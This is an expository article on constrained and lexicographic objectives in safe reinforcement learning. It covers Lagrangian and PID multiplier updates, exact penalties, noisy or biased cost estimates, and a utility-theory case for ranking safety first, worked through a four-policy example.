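# Constrained and lexicographic objectives in reinforcement learning when safety is measured with noise

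## What it means to put safety first, and how a safety measure can be wrong

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that takes actions) learns from the rewards that follow its actions. Constrained and lexicographic objectives are two ways to make the agent put safety above reward. An agent with a constrained objective maximizes reward while keeping its expected harm within a limit. An agent with a lexicographic objective first minimizes expected harm, then uses reward only to choose between equally safe courses of action. Researchers have applied both objectives to automated driving, and constrained objectives to language models.

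Both objectives need a number for the harm a policy causes. Engineers usually have only an estimate, from test runs, sensors or a trained network, and the two objectives respond differently when that estimate is wrong.

### Reward, cost and policy

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state (such as a car's position and speed) and takes an action (such as braking). It then receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. A policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state. Its expected reward, J_r(π), is the total reward in a run, averaged over the random outcomes. Many authors multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less.

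A constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP, adds a second signal, the cost, and a limit d on the expected cost J_c(π). J_c(π) is the same kind of sum as the expected return, with cost in place of reward. If a run costs 1 when it ends in failure and 0 otherwise, J_c(π) is the probability of failure. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines both expectations under the environment's true dynamics, which the agent does not know. The policy and the environment therefore determine J_c, even if nobody has measured it.

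A limit on an expected total lets good stretches offset bad ones. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (2026) gives an example in which a constraint value alternates between −1 (one unit under the limit) and +1 (one unit over) for an even number of rounds T. The values sum to zero, but adding up only the rounds over the limit gives a violation of T/2. Letting rounds offset each other is reasonable for a resource that can be balanced across rounds, but it is harder to defend for collisions.

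### Three statements of the problem

In an appendix on safety objectives, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, set three optimisation problems next to each other. They minimise risk and lost utility; in terms of reward and cost the problems are:

- Constrained: maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.
- Penalty: maximise J_r(π) − λJ_c(π), for a fixed price λ.
- Lexicographic: minimise J_c(π), then maximise J_r(π) among the policies that reach the minimum.

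The limit d is an amount of harm, and the weight λ is the amount of reward that offsets one unit of harm. Constrained methods also use a λ, as a multiplier that training adjusts until the policy meets the limit. The lexicographic problem requires neither d nor λ.

Four policies are enough to pull the three problems apart.

| Policy | True failure probability, J_c | Expected reward, J_r |
|---|---|---|
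| A | 0.020 | 10 |
| B | 0.021 | 40 |
| C | 0.050 | 60 |
| E | 0.065 | 80 |

If the limit is 0.06 and the agent must choose one policy outright, C solves the constrained problem, because E breaks the limit and C has the highest reward of the other three. The lexicographic solution is A, which has the lowest failure probability. Choosing A instead of B gives up 30 units of reward to avoid one failure in a thousand runs.

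The solution to the penalty problem is E when λ is below about 909, B when λ is between about 909 and 30,000, and A when λ is above 30,000. No fixed λ gives C, the constrained answer here, because C beats E only when λ exceeds about 1,333, and B beats C once λ exceeds about 690.

An agent that doesn't have to choose one policy outright can do better than C. If it tosses a weighted coin before each run and follows E with probability 0.886 and B otherwise, its failure probability is exactly 0.06 and its expected reward is about 75.5, compared with 60 for C. However, E, the policy it follows in most runs, breaks the limit on its own. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that an optimal policy in a constrained MDP may have to randomise like this, and that the best policy may depend on where the agent starts. They prove that finite lexicographic problems with discounting always have a deterministic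 policy that is best from every starting state.

They illustrate the three problems with a route to a target past an unsafe region, where the risk is the share of the route inside the region. A penalty can produce a route that cuts through the region. The lexicographic solution goes around it, and so does the constrained solution if the risk limit is zero. The two agree here because a route with zero risk exists. In the table, the lowest risk of any policy is 0.020, so the constrained problem has no solution if the limit is below that, while the lexicographic problem still has A as its solution.

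Shakerinava and colleagues derive this strict order from an axiom they call Safety First. Under this axiom, there is an outcome so bad that any gamble with even a tiny probability of it is worse than every gamble over safe outcomes. The axiom contradicts continuity, one of the four assumptions behind ordinary expected utility. Continuity requires that if someone prefers x to y and y to z, some mixture of x and z is exactly as good as y. Without continuity, a single scalar utility is no longer enough. One compares the probability of safety first, and considers anything else only if those probabilities are equal. A large enough λ can reproduce this order on a fixed list of policies, as 30,000 does above, but a new policy that is slightly safer than A and has much lower reward would require a larger λ.

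*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) extends the scheme to any number of reward signals, ranked by priority, and proves that its learning algorithms converge to lexicographically optimal policies. Under a strict ranking, reward matters only when policies tie exactly on safety, unless the designer allows some slack, meaning a shortfall from the safest value that still counts as a tie. Shakerinava and colleagues restrict lexicographic objectives to cases where the goals cannot be traded off, and acknowledge that such cases may be less common in practice.

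### What the agent has instead of the true cost

Everything so far took J_c as given. Training uses a safety measure Ĵ_c instead:

Ĵ_c(π) = J_c(π) + b(π) + ε(π)

Here b is the bias and ε the random error. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the vocabulary of metrology, distinguishes random error from systematic error. Random error varies unpredictably when someone repeats the measurement, and its average is generally taken to be zero. Systematic error stays constant or varies predictably, and anyone who knows its size can correct for it. JCGM reserves "measurement bias" for an estimate of the systematic error, but people in reinforcement learning use "bias" for the error itself. Both b and ε are written as functions of the policy π because they can differ between policies, and a bias that differs between policies can change their order.

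*Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* considers random errors such as those in meter readings and sampled estimates. It assumes only that the errors average zero given the past and have bounded second moments (roughly, a finite spread), so they may be skewed or depend on one another.

The simplest source of random error is too few trials. If J_c is estimated by running a policy n times and counting failures, the standard error is √(J_c(1 − J_c)/n). For policy A, a thousand runs give a standard error of about 0.0044, more than four times the difference in J_c between A and B.

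Road safety has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, that autonomous vehicles would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show how reliably they avoid deaths and injuries. Waymo, the driverless-car company, at one point withheld its comparison with human drivers in Atlanta because it had driven too few miles there for statistically significant results. By June 2026 it had driven more than 5.4 million miles in the city and, by its own analysis, had 86% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, a difference it calls significant. Waymo would expect a typical driver to have about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance. If such crashes occur independently, a fleet no safer than that driver would still have none about 30% of the time. The mileage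 may therefore be enough to assess injury crashes in general but far too little to assess the most serious ones.

Repeating a measurement does not remove bias, so a kitchen scale that reads 50 grams light will still do so after a thousand weighings. In reinforcement learning, training can also turn random error into bias. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in the cost critic, the network that estimates how much cost will follow an action. While a policy is over its cost limit, training favours the actions with the lowest estimated cost, and the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low.

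If two actions both have a true cost of 10, and the critic errs by +2 or −2 on each, independently and with equal chance, then each estimate is right on average. But the lower of the two estimates is 8 three times in four and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9. Gao and colleagues compared critics' estimates with the average cost over 1,000 episodes in two established constrained methods, and found the estimates consistently too low across several environments. Those averages also carry some random error, but that would not push every comparison in the same direction.

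A cost model can rank every run correctly and still be biased. Suppose five runs have true costs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40, and a model scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The true average is 10 but the model's is 3, so a policy that exceeds a limit of 6 would pass. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that this is a real risk when a network learns costs from people's comparisons of pairs of runs. The usual statistical model of such comparisons fits the ranking but tends to produce a symmetric spread of costs, while true costs often have a long upper tail because one collision leaves a robot in a position where more are likely.

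A learned safety measure can be wrong about behaviour unlike its training data, just as a spam filter trained on last year's messages may do well on similar messages but miss a new kind of fraud. Training the agent makes this problem worse because it changes the agent's behaviour, moving it away from the data used to train the measure. The measure's error can therefore grow as the policy's score improves. In the bad case, measured safety keeps improving while the true cost rises, which researchers call overoptimisation.

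*Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) tested this fault separately from others. Its planner samples candidate routes and filters them through a list of constraints in order of priority. In a small navigation task, with exact distances to the obstacle, the planner came within 0.23 units of the goal and kept 0.67 units clear of the obstacle. It did equally well when a network trained on the whole workspace replaced the exact distances. When the network had been trained only on the half to the left of the obstacle, the planner stalled and got no closer than 3.31 units to the goal.

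Adding noise of scale 0.35 to the exact distances also made the planner stall, at 3.94. This is probably because the planner judges a route by its worst step. Over eight steps, each with its own draw of noise, the lowest draw averages about half a unit below zero, so safe routes look unsafe. The cost critic has the same problem in the opposite direction, because taking a minimum over costs hides danger.

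The effect was the opposite when the planner had exact distances but a wrong internal model of how fast things move. It reached the goal and broke constraints in three of five trials. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues conclude that errors in the constraint signal cause excess caution, while errors in the dynamics cause false confidence. Five trials per condition in one toy task are not enough to establish a general rule, and the critics that Gao and colleagues measured erred towards danger rather than caution.

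**Noise in the agent's own observations.** Noisy observations can make a policy more dangerous because the agent applies a good rule to the wrong state, whereas the three faults above distort the estimate of how dangerous the policy is. A careful driver in fog, for example, brakes late because the car ahead appears late. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) measures this effect as the policy's expected cost with disturbed observations minus its expected cost with clean ones. It uses an adversary that tries to raise the cost while keeping the reward high so that nobody notices, which is a harsher test than natural disturbances such as fog. Tests with clean sensors will not reveal the extra cost, however many runs they include.

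### Chance that remains when the cost is known

These errors are all different from luck. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the events themselves. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) illustrates the difference with a coin. More flips improve the estimate of how often it lands heads, but each flip stays as random as before. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) uses the example of an agent built to play arcade games. The agent's uncertainty about how the game works is epistemic, and its uncertainty about the randomly chosen shape of the next Tetris piece is aleatoric.

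Suppose an engineer knows exactly how likely policy C is to fail, and the probability is 0.050. In a hundred runs she should expect five failures, give or take about two. Seven failures would not suggest that her figure was wrong, and knowing the probability would not have prevented any of them. Chance also causes random error when the probability is estimated from a short test. A longer test reduces that error but does not make the policy less likely to fail.

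J_c averages over this chance, so it does not distinguish frequent small harms from rare large ones with the same expected cost. A policy that does damage of 1 in every run and a policy that does damage of 100 in one run out of a hundred both have an expected cost of 1, and all three problems treat them as equally safe. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), a doctoral thesis, notes the same neutrality in a method that guards against uncertainty about the environment but takes expected values within each possible environment. Measuring J_c more accurately would not separate the two policies, so a designer who considers the rare disaster worse has to build that into the cost or replace the expectation with a measure that gives bad runs extra weight.

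## Constrained optimisation: a limit on cost and a penalty for exceeding it

Eitan Altman set out the theory of constrained MDPs in his 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, and researchers still use his framework. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) state it for any number of costs, each with its own limit. One cost is enough to explain the methods, and the problem is then to maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d. Most methods turn the limit into a penalty so that an ordinary learning algorithm can solve the problem.

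### Putting a price on cost

The Lagrangian combines reward, cost and limit in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The multiplier λ, which is never negative, is the penalty per unit of cost. L subtracts λ from J_r for each unit of cost over the limit d and adds λ for each unit under it. For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so maximising L is equivalent to maximising J_r − λJ_c.

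For any multiplier λ ≥ 0, the maximum of L over all policies is at least as large as the constrained optimum, because L is at least as large as the reward for every policy within the limit. The optimal multiplier, λ*, minimises this upper bound.

We can find λ* for the four policies from the earlier table. Their failure probabilities and rewards are 0.020 and 10 for A, 0.021 and 40 for B, 0.050 and 60 for C, and 0.065 and 80 for E. With a limit of 0.06, E has a Lagrangian of 80 − 0.005λ and B has 40 + 0.039λ. As λ rises, E's Lagrangian falls and B's grows until they are equal at λ = 40/0.044, or about 909. Both are then about 75.5, while C's is 69.1 and A's is 46.4. So λ* is about 909, and no policy within the limit can earn more than 75.5.

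The mixture of E and B described earlier earns exactly that, so it is the constrained optimum. There is still no fixed λ for which C, the best single policy within the limit, maximises the penalised objective.

To see why, we can plot each policy as a point, with cost on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis. Mixtures fill in the polygon between the points. Maximising J_r − λJ_c means sliding a line of slope λ upwards until it last touches the polygon, which always happens at a corner, or along a whole edge if two corners tie. C is not a corner, since it lies below the edge from B to E. The limit is a vertical line at 0.06, and it crosses that edge partway along. Constrained optima often have to randomise because a limit chosen without regard to the corners will usually cross an edge partway along, where each point is a mixture of two policies.

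The best policy can also depend on where runs start. Suppose that one run in ten now begins in a second state, where failure is impossible. The overall failure probability of E falls to 0.9 × 0.065 = 0.0585, which is within the limit, so the agent should follow E every time it starts in the original state, even though E is as dangerous there as before. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute such behaviour to constrained problems violating independence, another axiom of expected utility, as well as continuity. Independence requires that adding the same chance of the same third outcome to two gambles never changes which is better. Here, adding a 10% chance of a harmless start makes E better than the mixture, although E was worse before.

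### One round of training

The true cost of each policy isn't known in advance, so training has to find the policy and the penalty weight together. Each round typically has three steps.

1. Run the current policy and record its rewards and costs. Average the costs to get Ĵ_c, and use the data to update two critics, one for reward and one for cost.
2. Change the policy's parameters a little in the direction that increases J_r − λĴ_c.
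3. Set λ to max(0, λ + η(Ĵ_c − d)), where η is a step size.

The penalty weight rises while the measured cost Ĵ_c is over the limit and falls while it is under, so any error in Ĵ_c affects the weight. *SGPC* (2026) still describes this alternation as the typical method. Engineers can add it to most standard algorithms, and the resulting methods are named after the original algorithm, as in PPO-Lag and SAC-Lag.

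An early version for deep networks was *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018), which subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and trains a single critic on the result. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) keeps separate critics for reward and cost, because λ may change quickly and a combined critic would then be out of date. It also divides the policy's update by 1 + λ, since a large λ would otherwise cause a very large step.

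Constrained Policy Optimization, which Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel introduced in 2017, uses a quadratic approximation of the problem at each update to look for a better policy that is close to the current one and within the limit. It does not need a learned penalty multiplier. In theory, every policy in training stays close to satisfying the limit. In practice, the approximation has errors, and the method needs a special recovery step if it starts from a policy that is too dangerous. The simple multiplier method has often been safer. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark of robot tasks, found that multiplier methods generally had the best safety performance. Methods based on Constrained Policy Optimization kept rewards high but were less safe, especially on robots with many joints.

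### Why the price oscillates

The four policies also show that this loop can cycle between policies instead of converging. Suppose that each policy update finds the best single policy for the current λ, that Ĵ_c is exact, that λ starts at 0 and that η is 10,000. E is best at first. It is 0.005 over the limit, so λ rises by 50 a round and reaches 950 after 19 rounds. B is now best. It is 0.039 under the limit, so λ drops by 390, to 560, and E is best again. From then on the same pattern repeats every 44 rounds, with E chosen in 39 of them and B in 5.

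E's share is 39/44, or 0.886, which equals its weight in the mixed optimum. The loop's policies therefore average out to the optimum, but each one is either too dangerous or far too cautious. Engineers could store the policies and draw one at random for each run, but they usually deploy the last one.

Real policies change gradually, so the cost rises and falls in waves instead of jumping. Stooke and colleagues explain these waves with control theory. The update in step 3 makes λ a running total of past violations, which engineers call integral control. A driver who braked in proportion to her total speeding so far would brake hardest just as she got back to the limit, and would keep slowing well below it. Similarly, λ peaks just as the cost returns to d, and starts to fall only once the cost is below d.

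A smaller η does not stop the swings. Proofs that the method converges have relied on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy, so training may pass through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. Stooke and colleagues found that a larger step on the multiplier made the swings smaller and faster until they disappeared, but rewards then fell because the multiplier jumped between extremes.

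Their remedy is the PID controller, a standard device in industrial control whose initials stand for proportional, integral and derivative:

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

Δ is the current violation Ĵ_c − d, and I is the running total of violations, kept at or above zero. ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous round, or zero if the cost fell. K_P, K_I and K_D are adjustable weights on the proportional, integral and derivative terms, and setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers the ordinary method. The proportional term lets the Lagrange multiplier drop as soon as the violation shrinks, before the running total starts to fall. The derivative term raises the multiplier when cost is climbing, even if cost is still below the limit. The integral term is needed because the multiplier is usually above zero at the solution, where the violation is zero.

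Stooke and colleagues tested this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots seek goals among hazards. With a four-legged robot, the ordinary method's costs swung above and below the limit throughout training. Adding a proportional term damped the swings at all four limits they tried. The term also reduced the total violation during training in four environments, over a wide range of K_I. Each of those results is an average of only four runs.

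Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) propose a second remedy, prompted by language models, in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. They start from the fact that standard methods often guarantee a good average over rounds but not a good final policy. In the simplest case, one learner changes x to raise the product xy while another changes y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both take steps of size 0.1 at the same time, they spiral outwards, moving about 0.5% further from the solution each round.

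The optimistic method takes a trial step to predict where the policy and the Lagrange multiplier (the weight on the safety penalty) are going, then bases the real step on that prediction. Li and colleagues prove that the last policy converges to the optimum, assuming that training can choose any probability distribution over responses. With a neural network, which cannot represent every distribution, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on the errors in each update. Both proofs also rely on a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which makes the best policy change smoothly with the multiplier. The four-policy example has no such penalty, and if the agent can only switch between whole policies, damping cannot make it settle on a failure probability of 0.06.

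For their language model, they simplify the method and apply the prediction only to the penalty multiplier λ. If g is the violation in the current round and g′ the violation in the previous one, they update log λ in proportion to 2g − g′ instead of g. Summed over rounds, the extra terms g − g′ cancel except for the latest g, so log λ tracks the running total of violations plus the current violation. This amounts to proportional-integral control of log λ, which is nearly the same correction that another group reached from a different theory.

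In Li and colleagues' test, a 7-billion-parameter model met its safety constraint under the optimistic rule and did worse on safety under the ordinary one. However, they chose large step sizes to make the ordinary rule unstable, and they scored the results with learned reward and safety models rather than human judges. The test supports the claim about stability but gives little reason to expect an advantage at step sizes an engineer would choose.

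### What the price tells you about the limit

At the optimum, λ* is also the answer to a practical question: how much reward would a slightly looser limit bring? Write V(d) for the best reward that mixed policies can earn under the limit d. Now change the limit to d′, and let π′ be the best policy under the new limit. At the price λ*, no policy has a Lagrangian above V(d), so

J_r(π′) − λ*(J_c(π′) − d) ≤ V(d).

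By definition J_r(π′) is V(d′), and J_c(π′) is at most d′. Therefore

V(d′) ≤ V(d) + λ*(d′ − d).

The right-hand side is a line of slope λ* that touches the curve V at d and never falls below the curve. If V has no kink at d, the line is its tangent there, so a small change in the limit changes the best reward by about λ* times that change. In the example, loosening the limit from 0.060 to 0.061 adds 909 × 0.001, or about 0.9, to a reward of 75.5.

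There is a kink at a limit of 0.021, where B uses the whole allowance. Loosening the limit from there gains 909 reward per unit, while tightening it loses 30,000 per unit, so any value between these two rates can serve as λ*.

The derivation needs a finite λ* to exist. Mixing guarantees that some line touches V from above at every limit, because a coin toss between the best policies for two limits meets their average limit and earns their average reward, which means that V can't bend upwards. But at the lowest cost that any policy can reach, the touching line may be vertical. Slater's condition rules this out. It requires some policy π₀ whose cost is strictly below the limit. Putting π₀ into the same inequality also gives a ceiling on the price:

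λ* ≤ (V(d) − J_r(π₀)) / (d − J_c(π₀))

With A as π₀, the ceiling is about 1,636, and with B it is 909, which is the exact value. The denominator shrinks as the limit approaches the lowest attainable cost, so very tight limits can require very high penalties.

### What experiments found about the price

Spoor and colleagues measured how λ affects reward and cost in eight simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. Four are navigation tasks. The other four reward a walking or running robot for moving fast, while a cost discourages speeding. For each task, they trained policies at 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, repeating the training with ten random seeds for each value. They took λ* to be the value at which the average cost crossed a given limit.

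| Task | λ* at the tighter limit | λ* at the looser limit |
|---|---|---|
| Circle (limits 10 and 25) | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| Goal (10 and 25) | 4.67 | 2.31 |
| Button (10 and 25) | 7.95 | 4.33 |
| Push (10 and 25) | 2.24 | 0.73 |
| Hopper (25 and 400) | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Walker2d (25 and 400) | 1.19 | 0.53 |
| HalfCheetah (25 and 400) | 1.70 | 0.79 |
| Ant (25 and 400) | 1.28 | 0.61 |

As the theory predicts, the penalty weight λ falls in all eight tasks when the cost limit is loosened. At a limit of 25, λ varies about sixfold between tasks, so a value that works in one is a poor guide to another. Spoor and colleagues rescaled the training signal so that reward and cost have equal influence at λ = 1, which means these values are not in units of reward per unit of cost.

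They also plotted the best reward found at each level of cost, which is an empirical version of V. In Circle, the curve is steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it, so a limit of 15 makes it much harder to do the task well than a limit of 30 does. The curve for Hopper is steep, then flatter, then steep again above about 300. The true V cannot steepen again, so the last steep part probably reflects imperfect training or variation between seeds.

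Finally, they compared a fixed λ*, the ordinary multiplier update and a PID update at two limits per task, for 16 settings in all. The reported average cost was within the limit in 12 settings with the ordinary update, and in 9 with each of the other two methods. Some averages were only slightly over the limit, such as 25.35 against a limit of 25. No method was consistently best, even within a single task.

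This result is limited evidence against PID control because the comparison tested it at only one setting, with the derivative term off and the proportional and integral strengths both at 0.0001. With equal strengths, the proportional term has no more weight than one extra round in the running total, so it could provide little damping. Stooke and colleagues used proportional strengths of 0.25 and 1, usually far above the integral strength.

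The results with λ fixed at λ* are more surprising, since in theory this value solves the problem. In Circle with a limit of 25, it gave an average cost of only 4.75. In HalfCheetah with a limit of 400, the average was 284 and the standard deviation across seeds was 428. Spoor and colleagues attribute the error in Circle to the smoothing they used to estimate λ*. Another possible cause is that policies with very different costs can be almost equally good at the same λ. Among the four policies, this is true of B and E when λ is close to 909, so a slight difference in training can lead to either one.

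The other methods' results varied widely between seeds too. A method whose average cost is within the limit can still produce individual policies that exceed it, so Spoor and colleagues ask whether engineers should train against a stricter limit than the one they need.

### Charging only for the excess

A violation penalty is a different way to enforce a limit. It charges nothing up to d and a fixed rate μ beyond it:

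maximise J_r(π) − μ·max(0, Ĵ_c(π) − d)

The penalty weight μ only has to be large enough, whereas the multiplier has to be exactly right. If mixing is allowed and Ĵ_c is exact, any μ greater than λ* is large enough. A policy within the limit incurs no penalty, so its score is its reward, which is at most V(d). A policy over the limit has a reward of at most V(d) + λ*(J_c − d), so its score after the penalty is at most V(d) + (λ* − μ)(J_c − d), which is below V(d) when μ > λ*. The constrained optimum therefore has the best score, and in optimisation such a penalty is called exact.

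In the example, E scores 80 − 0.005μ. At μ = 1,000, E scores 75, less than the mixture's 75.5, so the penalty gives the right answer. At μ = 800, E scores 76, so the agent would choose it and break the limit. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for each step of policy training and allows μ to equal λ*. But E ties with the mixture when μ = λ*, so μ must be greater than λ* to exclude policies that break the limit.

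A violation penalty can select C if the agent must commit to one policy. C incurs no penalty, so it beats E when 80 − 0.005μ is less than 60, that is, when μ is above 4,000. A linear penalty on all cost never selects C because it keeps rewarding reductions in cost below the limit, and any coefficient high enough to rule out E also makes B score higher than C.

The penalty needs a sharp corner at the limit. A squared penalty, ρ·max(0, J_c − d)², is so small just above the limit that a slight excess always gains more reward than it loses to the penalty. Along the edge from B to E, each unit of excess adds 909 to the reward, so the best excess is 909/(2ρ). Even with ρ at one million, the policy is about 0.0005 over the limit. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties typically match the constrained problem only as the coefficient goes to infinity, and that large coefficients amplify the variance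 of the training signal.

A very high μ has disadvantages, though engineers are tempted to choose one because λ* is unknown in advance. Zhang and colleagues evaluate each new policy on data from the previous one, and show that the worst-case error from doing so grows in proportion to μ. A high μ also magnifies errors in Ĵ_c, and *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) explains that estimating the size of the violation separately from its gradient can bias the updates. Zhang and colleagues either raise μ gradually to a cap or put rewards and costs on a standard scale so that one value of μ suits many tasks.

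In one test of an exact penalty method, a simulated ant earns reward for moving in a circle but has to stay inside a safe region, with a cost limit of 50. Over five seeds, the method had an average reward of 254 at a cost of 46. PPO-Lag had a reward of 190 at a cost of 28, and Constrained Policy Optimization had 214 at a cost of 58. In a second task, the exact penalty method's average cost was 0.51, just over the limit of 0.5. An exact penalty leaves no room for error because it keeps no margin below the limit.

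*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to create a margin by rewarding policies for staying inside the limit. If x is the cost minus the limit, the basic penalty is x when x is positive and α(eˣ − 1) when x is negative, so the reward for extra safety levels off at α. This moves the policy away from the limit, but the penalty is no longer exact, and the size of the move depends on the units of cost. When costs are small probabilities, the curve is almost straight. With α = 1 and a penalty rate of 1,000, it acts in the example much like a penalty proportional to cost and selects B.

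### When no policy meets the limit

If the limit is 0.015, no policy meets it, because even the safest policy, A, has a failure probability of 0.020. The multiplier λ therefore rises in every round. With η at 10,000 as before, λ passes 909 after two rounds, and the agent switches from E to B. λ then rises by 60 a round, and after 484 rounds with B it passes 30,000, above which A is best, so the agent follows A from then on. λ keeps growing without bound, and the agent has in effect stopped trading reward for safety. It ends up with the lexicographic solution, although the designer asked for something else and the training log shows only that the agent keeps breaking the limit.

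With a violation penalty, by contrast, every policy is now over the limit, so the penalty rises linearly, by μ per unit of excess. At μ = 1,000 the agent chooses B. A capped multiplier also ends up acting as a fixed linear weight, equal to the cap. Caps are common. Spoor and colleagues, for instance, use a maximum of 100 in their PID runs.

A growing penalty multiplier can cause trouble even when the limit is attainable. If training starts from a dangerous policy, the running total of violations may become very large before the policy improves, and the agent then stays too cautious until the total falls. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) addresses this by replacing the total with a weighted average of past violations, which stays bounded. But if the policy settles exactly at the limit, the average shrinks to zero, and so does the multiplier.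 Some violation therefore has to remain to hold the multiplier at λ*. With proportional and integral strengths K_P and K_I, a steady policy will exceed the limit by λ*/(K_P + K_I).

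## Lexicographic optimisation: safety first, reward only to break ties

A lexicographic order ranks lists of numbers the way a dictionary orders words, by the first position where they differ. If that position is k, u ranks above v when u_k > v_k. To put safety first, we give each policy the pair (−J_c(π), J_r(π)), whose first entry rises as the true cost falls. In the earlier example, policy A has the pair (−0.020, 10) and policy B has (−0.021, 40). A ranks higher because −0.020 > −0.021, and the rewards are not compared.

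*Multiobjective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2015) traces lexicographic optimisation to work by Mitten and Sobel in the 1970s on "ordinal dynamic programming". In 1998 Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari gave learning algorithms for it in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*. Their example is a hungry donkey between two plates of food. If it eats from one plate, someone may steal the other, so it guards both and starves. They rank eating first and preventing theft second, but they stop counting food beyond what the donkey needs to survive. Without that cut-off, a policy that let the donkey eat slightly more would always rank higher, however many thefts it allowed. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a general description of orderings with such cut-offs.

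Gabor and colleagues also tested a strict order on tic-tac-toe, where ties are common because a game has only three results. One learner ranked the result first and a quick finish second, while another considered only the result. After training against a random opponent, the first learner avoided defeat in every line of play it could reach, and the second did so in 74%. However, the first learner's advantage came mostly from exploration, because the extra criterion made untried moves look attractive. The second did about as well once it explored more.

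### The case from utility theory

Ordinary expected utility theory assumes four axioms. Completeness requires that a person can compare any two gambles. Transitivity requires that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The other two are independence and continuity, which came up earlier. If a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, the person acts as if maximising the expected value of a single number.

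In 1954 Melvin Hausner characterised the preferences that are possible without the continuity axiom. As Shakerinava and colleagues state his theorem, preferences satisfy the other three axioms exactly when some list of d utilities represents them, with gambles ranked lexicographically by their expected utilities. Ordinary expected utility is the case d = 1. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* gives a simpler derivation, which sorts the differences between outcomes into classes and shows that these classes produce the levels of the order.

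By the theorem, we can add any multiple of the safety entry to the reward entry without changing the ranking, because reward matters only between policies that tie on safety, and tied policies receive the same addition. An engineer who already ranks safety first therefore gains nothing by also subtracting a safety penalty from the reward. However, adding even a tiny multiple of the reward entry to the safety entry can change the ranking.

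Hausner's theorem does not specify how many entries the utility vector has. Shakerinava and colleagues derive exactly two from their Safety First axiom, and they keep continuity only for gambles over safe outcomes.

A and B show how the axiom leads to the order. Suppose failure is the unsafe outcome. Both policies fail with probability at least 0.020, and independence lets us remove this shared part from the comparison. The rest of A is certainly safe, while the rest of B fails with probability 0.001/0.98, or about 0.001. Under Safety First, any chance of failure is worse than none, so B is worse, whatever the rewards. The same steps work for any two policies with different failure probabilities. If the probabilities are equal, only the safe outcomes are left to compare.

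The resulting utility of a safe outcome is (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility, and every unsafe outcome has utility (−1, 0). Reward earned in a run that later fails therefore does not count. Suppose two policies both fail in 2% of runs. The first earns 10 in each safe run and nothing in failed runs, while the second earns 9.9 in each safe run and 20 before each failure. Their expected rewards J_r are 9.8 and about 10.1, so the second policy ranks higher in the lexicographic problem as stated earlier but lower under the axiom. The axiom also treats all unsafe outcomes as equally bad, so it is better suited to a cost that records whether a run failed than to one that adds up minor damage.

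*Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* proves a closely related theorem for preferences that are continuous within one set of outcomes and incommensurable outside it. Neither theorem shows that anyone ought to have such preferences. Many people will drive across town for a better dinner, but if death were an unsafe outcome in the sense of the axiom, they should not, because the trip slightly raises their chance of dying.

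### Why one policy works from every start

A constrained optimum may require choosing between policies at random, and it can change when some runs start in a harmless state. Neither applies to a lexicographic optimum. Tossing a coin between A and B gives a failure probability above A's 0.020, so the mixture ranks below A. If one run in ten starts in a state where failure is impossible, every policy's failure probability is multiplied by 0.9, and A is still the safest.

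A constraint sets one limit on the agent's cost across all its runs, so how much cost it should accept in one state depends on how much it accepts in the others and how often it visits them. A lexicographic objective has no shared limit, so in each state the agent can keep the actions with the lowest attainable future cost and take the one among them with the highest future reward.

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a policy is optimal from every starting state exactly when it chooses actions this way. They illustrate the rule with a small map that has a large reward on the right. From one starting state, going left is safer, so the agent goes left and gives up the reward. From another, both directions are equally safe, so the agent goes right to get the reward.

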